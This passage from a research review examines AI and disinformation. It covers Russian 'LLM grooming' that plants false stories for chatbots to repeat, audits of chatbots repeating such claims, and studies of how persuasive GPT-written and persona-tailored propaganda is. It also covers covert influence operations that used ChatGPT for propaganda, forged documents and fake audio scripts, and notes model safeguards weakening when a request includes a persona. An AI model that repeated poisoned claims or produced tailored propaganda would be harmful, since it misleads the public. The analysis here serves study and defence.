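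This combination of enormous output and tiny readership led some researchers to conclude that the articles were meant for machines. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued this in a NewsGuard report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". They also questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time. The tactic of writing for machines became known as LLM (large language model) grooming.

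Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and the explanation. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers, that its questions were obscure and designed to evade safety filters, and that it had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test, giving 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 per cent, and four of those used the link to support the claim.

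Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions, while data voids would produce them only for narrow ones. Of the 34 answers, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts matched to obscure Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came from prompts about broad claims that the mainstream press had already debunked. On this account, an ordinary user would see these links only after asking a very specific question on a neglected subject, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

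Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that their test was small, and some of its details are less reassuring than the 5 per cent figure. Of the 30 answers that linked to a Pravda site without using it to support the claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. A third of the 30 presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

The two explanations, data voids and deliberate corruption, are more compatible than the argument between them suggests. If a propaganda site invents a battle, no honest newspaper will have covered it, so the invention creates its own data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. The propaganda network supplies the false story, and the chatbot cites it because there are no better sources. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, also treats both explanations as correct.

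Neither test can show whether the network's articles have changed what models learn in training. A link in an answer is evidence that the chatbot found the page by searching, and a false answer without a link could have come from any source. The developers of TildeOpen filter the network's sites out of their Russian training text as a precaution, but this does not show what effect the sites would have if left in.

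### Figures from 2026

Four tests from 2026 asked chatbots about false claims already in circulation, and their results differ widely.

| Test | Questions about | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January | 10 false claims in the news | 11 chatbots | Repeated the claim more than 28% of the time |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July | 15 claims spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies | 6 chatbots with web search | Debunked the claim about three quarters of the time |
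| Demos, published by July | Claims from one Russian outlet under EU sanctions | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Supported the claim in 16.6%, refuted it in 52% |
| GDI, published in October | Claims without mainstream coverage | 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeated the claim in 70% and 71% |

The January figure, from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), is lower than the 35 per cent of August 2025, but results vary a lot between audits. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded a failure rate, counting both false answers and refusals, of 40 per cent in June 2025 and 25 per cent in July. Each audit tests about ten claims, so a few hard ones can change the result by that much.

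NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives the most encouraging result, with about three quarters of answers debunking the false claim. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard asked two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for instance, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot rejected the premise. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion, so the remaining quarter includes muddled answers as well as plain failures. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and raised doubts about the story only in the sixth paragraph.

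NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often than those results, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims they covered. Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. The objection is fair and applies to all four tests, which deliberately used false claims. Their figures apply to questions about a circulating falsehood, and the share of all news answers that are false is probably much lower.

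The figures for the think tank Demos come from two accounts of the same report. Miller, who wrote the report with Perry and Devine, gives the 16.6 per cent figure in *AI Manipulation*, and InternetUA's Ukrainian news item *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) gives the rest. A further 31 per cent of answers, not shown in the table, used the outlet's claims without mentioning where they came from, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a sanctioned source.

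*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used the hardest questions and reports the highest rates. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and almost nowhere else. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude stated it as true in 28 per cent (about 20 per cent of all its answers) and Mistral in 48 per cent (about 34 per cent of all its answers). When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral replied that it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts at the question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to reporting it as settled fact.

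Together, the tests support Alyukov and colleagues on where the danger lies. Chatbots do well when journalists have already debunked a claim and badly when nobody has written about it. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, described by NPR, finds the same pattern, with AI tools giving more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. But GDI's figures show that these gaps in reliable coverage are a serious weakness, including in current models.

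Blocking unreliable sites does not supply the accurate information that is missing. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the share of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 in 34 to 1 in 34. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

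Citation counts need particular care, because a chatbot can cite a source for a true statement or to correct a false one. FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, found state-aligned media cited in 57 per cent of chatbot answers. The most cited of these outlets included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as China Daily.

### Training models to leave things out

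A model can make errors even when its sources are good. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources cited. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. Google replied that its overviews sometimes combine several pages.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a program could avoid falsehoods altogether by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be nearly useless for writing news. The practical problem is to get a model to leave out what it is unsure of and keep the rest. Tests that reward guessing get in the way, and they are the norm: of ten prominent benchmarks that the paper examines, only one gives even partial credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes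 stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which is the same as $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90 per cent sure.

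Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Only Say What You Know* that training small open models to decline whole questions works poorly for longer texts. They scored each text on how many of its claims a web search supported and on how much correct information it contained. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, to abstain when unsure cut its average score from 65.6 to 30.2 because it left out so much correct information.

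Luo and colleagues' own method works on single statements. The model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then writes an answer from the reliable steps. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6. The largest gain was on short biographies, where Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.2 to 61.1. Like news stories, these consist mostly of names and dates. To make the training examples, the researchers had GPT-5 remove or soften claims that rested on unreliable steps. This increased the share of supported claims from 67.8 to 79.8 per cent, so about one claim in five was still unsupported.

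Larger models know more and make fewer such errors, but whatever the model's size, the method learns what is reliable from web searches, and a search may find nothing about a footbridge in a small village. A true statement about its opening and an invented one would then look equally unsupported, and the editor would have to ask someone who was there.

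## What generated news does to its readers

A resident who reads a false report that the village footbridge has collapsed may believe it, may fail to notice that a language model wrote it, and may forward it to the neighbours. These reactions do not always go together. People forward stories they doubt, and a reader who knows that a model wrote an article may still believe it. Most experiments measure only one or two of the three reactions, and most give every reader the same text.

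### Telling false from true, and machine from human

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked people to judge whether tweets were true and, separately, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. The 220 tweets covered 11 subjects that attract misconceptions, such as vaccine safety, the shape of the Earth and whether 5G is linked to Covid-19. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote 55 true and 55 false tweets, and real users had written the same number of each. The researchers dropped incomplete and implausibly fast answers, which left 697 of 869 respondents.

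| Type of tweet | Truth judged correctly | Origin judged correctly | Time to judge truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 67% | 29.1 seconds |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% | 21.0 seconds |
| False, by a person | 92% | 60% | 23.3 seconds |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% | 19.9 seconds |

In an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, respondents missed 11 per cent of the false tweets that GPT-3 wrote and 8 per cent of those that people wrote, a small but statistically reliable difference. They also recognised accurate tweets more often when GPT-3 had written them, by a margin four times as large, and judged them faster. The researchers suggest that GPT-3's text may be easier to read, and propose using it to write public health messages, with trained people checking the facts. The best-known experiment on generated disinformation therefore also gives some support to the positive-applications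 defence, although a three-point difference would still help someone who posts thousands of falsehoods.

Respondents judged 67 per cent of the true tweets by people to be human-written, along with 66 per cent of the true tweets by GPT-3 and 60 per cent of the false tweets from each source. Their guesses depended a little on whether a tweet was true and hardly at all on whether a person or GPT-3 had written it. They seem to have sensed this, since their average confidence in telling people from machines fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale during the survey, while their confidence in spotting disinformation rose from 3.05 to 3.49.

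The test made falsehoods easier to catch than in ordinary life. Respondents knew that some tweets were false and were looking for them, and the myths were famous. Chen and Shu's evaluators, who caught few of the news stories that ChatGPT had made up, presumably knew nothing that contradicted them. Most adults know that the Earth isn't flat, but only someone who lives nearby is likely to know that a report of a collapsed footbridge is false. Spitale and colleagues also left out tweets in which GPT-3 had not followed their instructions. It complied with 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets but only 80 of 102 requests for false ones.

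Longer generated texts do not seem much easier for readers to recognise. Spitale and colleagues cite a test in which people distinguished GPT-3's articles of about 500 words from human ones with 52 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing. Newer models write even better, and *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title. It also reviews experiments by Kreps and colleagues, in which readers found generated news articles at least as credible as human ones.

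### Agreement with propaganda

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) points out that persuasion and a good opinion of the message often occur together, but that improving people's opinion of the message does not necessarily change their attitudes. An experiment on persuasion therefore has to ask readers about an article's claim as well as about the article itself.

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short propaganda articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and summed up the main claim of each in a sentence. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall. They then gave GPT-3 davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, a sentence or two from each original, along with some unrelated propaganda articles as models of style,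 and had it write three new articles on each subject.

In December 2021, 8,221 American adults gave their opinion on the claims. Each person read articles on two of the six subjects, and their answers about the other four served as the control.

| What respondents had read on the subject | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
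| GPT-3, without two articles that never made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written input | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better-written input and only the best article on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3 achieved most of the effect of the human propagandists, and a fluent English speaker could close the remaining gap with a little editing. The figure of 52.7 per cent overstates how well GPT-3 did, because the "best" article was chosen by its score in the survey itself, and the highest of three scores is always partly luck. A propagandist could pick articles by eye or pay people to rate them, as Goldstein and colleagues suggest, but would not reliably pick the same ones.

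Only 38.7 per cent of those who read the original propaganda thought it trustworthy, fewer than agreed with its claim, so some must have accepted a claim from an article they did not trust. Readers were at least as likely to trust GPT-3's articles as the original propaganda, and at least as likely to think them well written.

Respondents read one article on each subject, with nobody to contradict it, and answered in the same survey, so we don't know how many still agreed a week later. Most had probably never thought about the claims before, which makes people easier to persuade. Goldstein and colleagues argue that their figures may be a lower bound, since later models write better and a propagandist can show the same person many articles, but they did not test the effect of either.

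The marginal harm of a text generator depends on how its output compares with the original propaganda. The human articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points. GPT-3's articles did not raise it further, except in the doubtful last row, but they were much cheaper to produce and written in better English.

### The combined evidence up to 2025

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the experiments that set a model directly against human persuaders. Their search ended in May 2025 and found 112 different papers, of which only seven met their conditions. These seven had 17,422 participants and gave 12 separate results. To put the results on one scale, Hölbling and colleagues used Hedges' $g$:

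$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{model}} - \bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s} .$$

The two averages are the mean persuasion scores of people who received the model's message and of people who received a human one, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. The combined $g$ was 0.02, which does not differ significantly from zero. If scores on a 101-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, the gap would be about 0.6 points.

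The studies compare the model with a human persuader, so a $g$ near zero means that the model did about as well as a person, not that its messages failed to persuade. The messages also do not have to be false; the health studies include some in favour of vaccination.

An average of zero can also hide large differences. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies. Together, the model, the subject and the form of the exchange explained 82 per cent of it. But fitting several factors to only 12 results tends to produce a good fit whether or not the factors matter, and none of them was statistically significant by itself.

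The seven studies contain little evidence about current models writing news. Seven of the 12 results, with 7,703 participants, come from single written messages, and the newest model used for those was GPT-4, from 2023. Only Goldstein and colleagues studied propaganda. The two newest models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, persuaded people in conversation, and one of the papers on them is *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Models have improved a great deal since then. It would be surprising if a 2026 model wrote worse propaganda than GPT-3, but how much better it does with a single article has not been measured.

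### A propaganda site before and after AI

Experiments cannot show whether real propagandists gain anything from using a language model. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found a case where they could check this. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional design. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation.

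Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied its articles almost word for word from a few other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, an American site, and RT, Russia's state broadcaster. From that day it reworded stories from elsewhere but kept their facts, quotations and pictures. One article published that day carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. In other articles, the operators forgot to delete model-generated notes that described the text as taking a cynical tone towards NATO or favouring Republicans over Democrats. The notes also showed that the operators had a model score possible source stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

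Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023 and compared daily output before and after the switch. Output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that as the baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as hiring more staff.

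The site also began to draw on Fox News and on Russian state media in translation, which a model could rewrite with the desired slant. To measure the range of subjects, Wack and colleagues had a statistical program sort the text into 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the article that belongs to topic $i$. Entropy is zero for an article on one topic and rises as an article mixes more of them. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence of a wider range than it first seems, because it measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site that published one pure article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The change of sources is more direct evidence. A separate classifier found much more about guns and crime after the switch, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine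 and Israel.

To test persuasion, they picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period at random and showed them to 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, and the switch did not reduce their willingness to share the articles. This is one of the few results on sharing, and it measures only what people said they would do.

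DC Weekly therefore published more articles without a measurable loss of quality, which agrees with what Goldstein and colleagues had found in their survey. The older articles came from partisan writers elsewhere, so GPT-3 was being compared with experienced human writers. But the generated articles probably mattered less than the more than a dozen entirely fictional stories that DC Weekly also published, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think that the rewritten news mainly served to make the site look like a working newspaper. After the site was exposed, the operation quickly set up similar ones that posed as local papers in other American cities.

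### Invented institutes and journalists

People running influence operations in 2026 had much better models than GPT-3, yet in the operations OpenAI has described, people still did much of the writing. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that it had banned accounts promoting an "International Burke Institute". The institute's website gave an address in Israel, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts, and published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia.

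ChatGPT wrote posts advertising the site and replies to other people's posts, but not the site's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including a paper on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light, probably because someone had machine-translated a Russian text. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026), wrote that the site also listed her colleagues without their agreement. According to the page's summary, ChatGPT helped to build the institute, a larger role than OpenAI describes.

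OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two more operations. The Russian one, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, ran a Social Research Center in Latin America under a fictitious director, Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees apparently did the research in good faith and produced much of what the centre published. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

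They did use it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two of the operation's fake recordings. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which appeared during protests in Bolivia, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

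The Iranian operation comes closest to the generated news that critics of text generators have in mind. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and offered editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under those names, published between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen mostly small or medium-sized outlets. Antoniuk reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write the pitches to editors. It is unclear how much of each article the model wrote, since "improve" could mean correcting the grammar or rewriting the whole article.

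### Stolen brands, cloned voices and video

Many other fakes depend on a trusted name. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* (September 2026) reported that Russian operations' use of real news brands had risen by 850 per cent in a year. According to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026), NewsGuard counted at least 906 fake reports under the names of outlets in 21 countries between March 2023 and September 2026, and traced them to three campaigns linked to the Kremlin. Euronews was imitated most often, in 82 reports. *Fakenews. Aumentam reportagens falsas nos media europeus atribuídas à Rússia* (2026), in the Portuguese newspaper Observador, adds that 85 of the fakes concerned the French presidential election and that the campaigns grow more active before elections.

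Disinformation operators put a news outlet's logo and graphics on a smear and sometimes clone a reporter's voice. NewsGuard's *Russia's Latest Target* describes AI-generated videos in which they imitated its own reports to spread false claims about Moldova. A model may well have written the script for such a video too, but most viewers would ignore the same words from an anonymous account.

Articles also circulate under the names of news outlets that did not publish them. The German broadcaster DW reports that German authorities found dozens of cloned news websites, including a fake *Der Spiegel*, belonging to a Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger. A person or a model can write the articles on the fake *Spiegel*, and in either case readers trust them because the site looks like the real one.

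*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* (2026), a study by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in the UK had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged 94 of the items substantively misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They saw a real potential for specific harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, in 46 items and little or none in the other 66. They did not measure the items' effect on anyone, and they say that the sample is not exhaustive.

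The sample consisted of videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. Only the chatbot statements are text, and they belong with the errors and planted stories that chatbots repeat, not with articles generated for publication.

Text therefore accounts for a small share of the recorded deception. Among the cases here, only DC Weekly relied on a model for most of its published writing. The Iranian operators used one to polish their articles. In the Burke Institute's case, a model wrote advertisements for copied work, and the false claims in Latin America that drew official denials spread as audio. NewsGuard's 906 reports and most kinds of item in Full Fact's sample depend on pictures, voices or borrowed names. Not all of these count as harm from text generators, so they cannot all support a case against publishing a method that controls text. Some do need a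 written script, but a short script to be read aloud needs very little control over the writing.

### What limited their reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. According to Johnson, few of the operations OpenAI tracks score above 2. The Burke Institute reached the lower end of 3. Its posts typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. The October operations scored higher, with 5 for the Russian one and 4 for the Iranian one, and were the first that OpenAI has reported as having a high impact.

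Getting an audience is much harder than generating text. In KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* (2024), Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said that a model can help operators produce more text and translate it better, but they still need a credible way to put it in front of people. The 2026 cases fit this well. The Iranian operators' generated comments in English and Persian attracted few likes, views or replies, while one of the outlets that accepted their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than those posted by fake accounts.

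This also explains the appeal of stolen brands, which come with trust the operators could not earn themselves. According to DW, fakes usually spread when many obscure accounts post them and a few prominent people pick some up, knowingly or not. Most fail, but when a member of Congress repeats a story, as with the one about Zelensky's yachts, the quality of its prose no longer matters much.

Better models have so far had less effect than researchers feared. In *Cheap Tricks* (2025), a report for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy recall that researchers had expected generative AI to produce more sophisticated operations that could deceive voters. The report's subtitle instead uses the term "AI slop", meaning cheap, low-quality generated material. OpenAI thought the October operations closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some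 of the work easier.

Models could still help generated news reach the readers it lacks. They can write a separate pitch for every editor, and accounts described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. Chatbots can also repeat claims from a false page to people who never visit it, and counts of views or followers don't include those people.

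The Breakout Scale does not measure belief either. Some people who heard the Bolivian recording must have worried about their water supply, and others may have heard of it only through the denial, but both groups help to show that the campaign had spread. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion. The surveys found effects on belief after a single reading under artificial conditions, while the field records show only reach. Nobody has yet measured both reach and belief in the same real campaign.

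### Undetected operations

All of these records come from operations that somebody noticed, often because the operators made a mistake. DC Weekly left the model's notes in its articles. OpenAI found the Burke Institute while investigating generated social media posts, and noted in its report that using AI as a supporting tool can expose the rest of an operation. The operators of Dark Clark described their work, including wages and hiring, to a chatbot whose owner was looking for such operations. The operators' reports also claimed successes, but staff have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors, so OpenAI had to look for outside evidence such as fact-checks and official denials.

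Records of detected propaganda operations can make operators look more careless than they are. Suppose that 80 of 100 operations are careless and 20 careful, and that investigators find half of the careless ones but only one in 20 of the careful ones. They would find 41 operations, 40 of them careless, and anyone judging by the record would think that nearly all operators were careless, when a fifth were careful. If careful operators also reach more readers, the records make generated propaganda look less effective than it is.

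The records may also be biased in the opposite direction and contain too many successes, because a campaign that spreads widely attracts fact-checkers and official denials, while one that fails may never be noticed. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so the small number of high-impact operations on record does not prove that they are rare.

Generated text is probably under-represented in these records compared with cloned voices and stolen logos. When a fake appears under the name of Euronews, Euronews can say that it never made the report, and NewsGuard can add it to the count. A plausible article on an unknown website harms no particular brand, and readers cannot tell that a model wrote it. It enters the records only if someone checks the facts and finds out how the text was produced. NewsGuard's 850 per cent rise may also partly reflect a harder search for fakes.

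OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. Guide-phrase methods run on downloaded models, so if someone has used Collocation2Text to steer a news story towards a false phrase, these records probably wouldn't show it.

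## How text is tailored to individuals and what tailoring adds

DC Weekly showed every visitor the same articles, but a language model can just as easily write a separate version for each reader. If people find those versions more convincing, methods for controlling generated text do more harm than experiments with a single article suggest, and it is harder to justify publishing those methods by pointing to their positive applications.

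### From facts about a reader to a version of the text

To tailor a text, the writer adds facts or guesses about a reader, such as age, job and politics, to the request. The model then produces a version whose examples, values and tone suit that reader. For example, two messages could make the same false claim that the council will close the new footbridge for a year. The one for a mother whose children cross it to get to school might open with their longer walk on a wet morning, while the one for a retired gardener who distrusts the council might open with the cost of the bridge.

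In Liang and colleagues' formula for controlled text, the description of the reader becomes part of the condition $C$, whether or not it is accurate.

Writers can tailor text to a group, a known individual or someone in conversation. For a group, a persona such as "retired, rural, conservative" is enough, and everyone who fits it gets the same version. Tailoring to an individual takes data about that person. Political campaigns can find some of it in voter databases, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) lists research in which computers inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, Reddit posts and the pictures people liked on Flickr. In a conversation, the model may need no data in advance, because the reader supplies it. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a local candidate's chatbot discussing housing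 with a voter. When the voter turns out to care more about schools than transit, the chatbot rebuilds its case for the housing policy around schools.

### What models match well and badly

Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, tested how well models tailor false stories to groups. They took 324 false narratives from fact-checkers' collections and had eight models write them up for 150 personas. Each persona combined one of six countries, one of five generations and one of five political positions from far left to far right. The models wrote in English, Russian, Portuguese or Hindi, depending on the country. The resulting collection, AI-TRAITS, has about 1.6 million texts, including untailored versions for comparison and three attempts at each request.

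Qwen, one of the eight models, then judged whether each text reflected the reader's country, politics and generation. The table gives the share of texts that did.

| Model | Country | Politics | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 99.4% | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 75.6% | 51.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 88.7% | 63.3% | 29.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 93.1% | 50.1% | 30.3% |
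| Llama 3 | 78.1% | 36.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.6% | 47.8% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 63.8% | 36.5% | 22.7% |

Country was the easiest attribute for every model. A writer can signal a country by naming a city or a politician, and tailoring increased place names more than any other kind of detail. Most models did worst on the reader's generation, and there is no equally simple way to signal that a text is for a 40-year-old rather than a 25-year-old. Seven of the eight models did best in English and six did worst in Hindi. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95.7 per cent in English and 66.1 per cent in Hindi.

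The three commercial models scored far better than the five open ones, and guide-phrase methods need open models. But the open models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what people can do with a model today.

The scores are also less exact than they look, because people find it hard to judge whether a text is tailored. Leite and colleagues had two annotators label each text in a sample and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.10 in Hindi to 0.48 in Portuguese, even after the researchers merged "moderate" and "high" tailoring into one category. After a third annotator settled the disagreements, 120 of the 270 usable texts counted as tailored.

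On average, the models' safeguards held less well when a request included a persona.

A model can invent details to suit the reader. One AI-TRAITS text, written for a right-wing American baby boomer, centres its false story on a 67-year-old retired Marine from Texas. A classifier detected an average of 4.28 different persuasion techniques in each tailored text, compared with 3.01 in each untailored one. Texts for Indian and Brazilian readers used the most techniques, and texts for readers at the political extremes used more than texts for centrists.

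Leite and colleagues did not test whether these texts changed anyone's mind. A story can have plenty of rhetoric and a hero of the reader's own age and town without convincing the reader.

### When tailoring can help

Tailoring can add something only if different messages work best on different people. Write $\tau_i(m)$ for the number of points by which message $m$ moves reader $i$. With $n$ readers, the most that tailoring can add to the best single message is

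$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_m \tau_i(m) \;-\; \max_m \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\tau_i(m).$$

Suppose one version of the footbridge rumour, about money, moves the gardener by 6 points and the mother by 2, while another, about the walk to school, moves the gardener by 3 and the mother by 5. Each version averages 4 points. Giving each reader the version that works better on them averages 5.5, so tailoring adds 1.5 points. Now suppose the money version moves the gardener by 6 and the mother by 5, while the school version moves the gardener by 4 and the mother by 3. The money version works better on both readers, so tailoring adds nothing.

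The second situation seems to be common in politics. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) cite research in which persuasive political messages moved people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits. They also cite a large test by Tappin and colleagues in which microtargeting, meaning tailoring messages to people's personal data, helped only on some issues. Even where $G$ is large, a writer gets the full benefit only by choosing the right version every time.

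### A single message to each reader

Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with GPT-4 in 2023. They asked American adults for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. A program passed between one and nine of these facts to GPT-4, which wrote each person a message of about 200 words while they waited. Other participants read an untailored message, a message tailored to facts that were wrong for them, or nothing. The final sample was 8,587 people. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of message raised support for a policy position, compared with reading nothing.

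| Issue | Tailored | Untailored | Tailored to wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The untailored message did significantly better on China and NATO, and there was no reliable difference on the other two issues or on average. Hardly any message moved opinion on renewable energy, which most people already supported. Giving GPT-4 nine facts instead of one did not make its messages more persuasive.

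Readers did notice the tailoring. Those who got a correctly tailored message were 4.3 points more likely than those who got the untailored one to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, and 3 points more likely to think an AI had written it.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations for the result. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may be inaccurate about what particular groups believe. Or it may correctly identify a group's most common view but attribute it to every member, producing messages that seem stereotyped. A better model than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, might avoid the last two problems. After Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that it does not show that tailoring cannot work.

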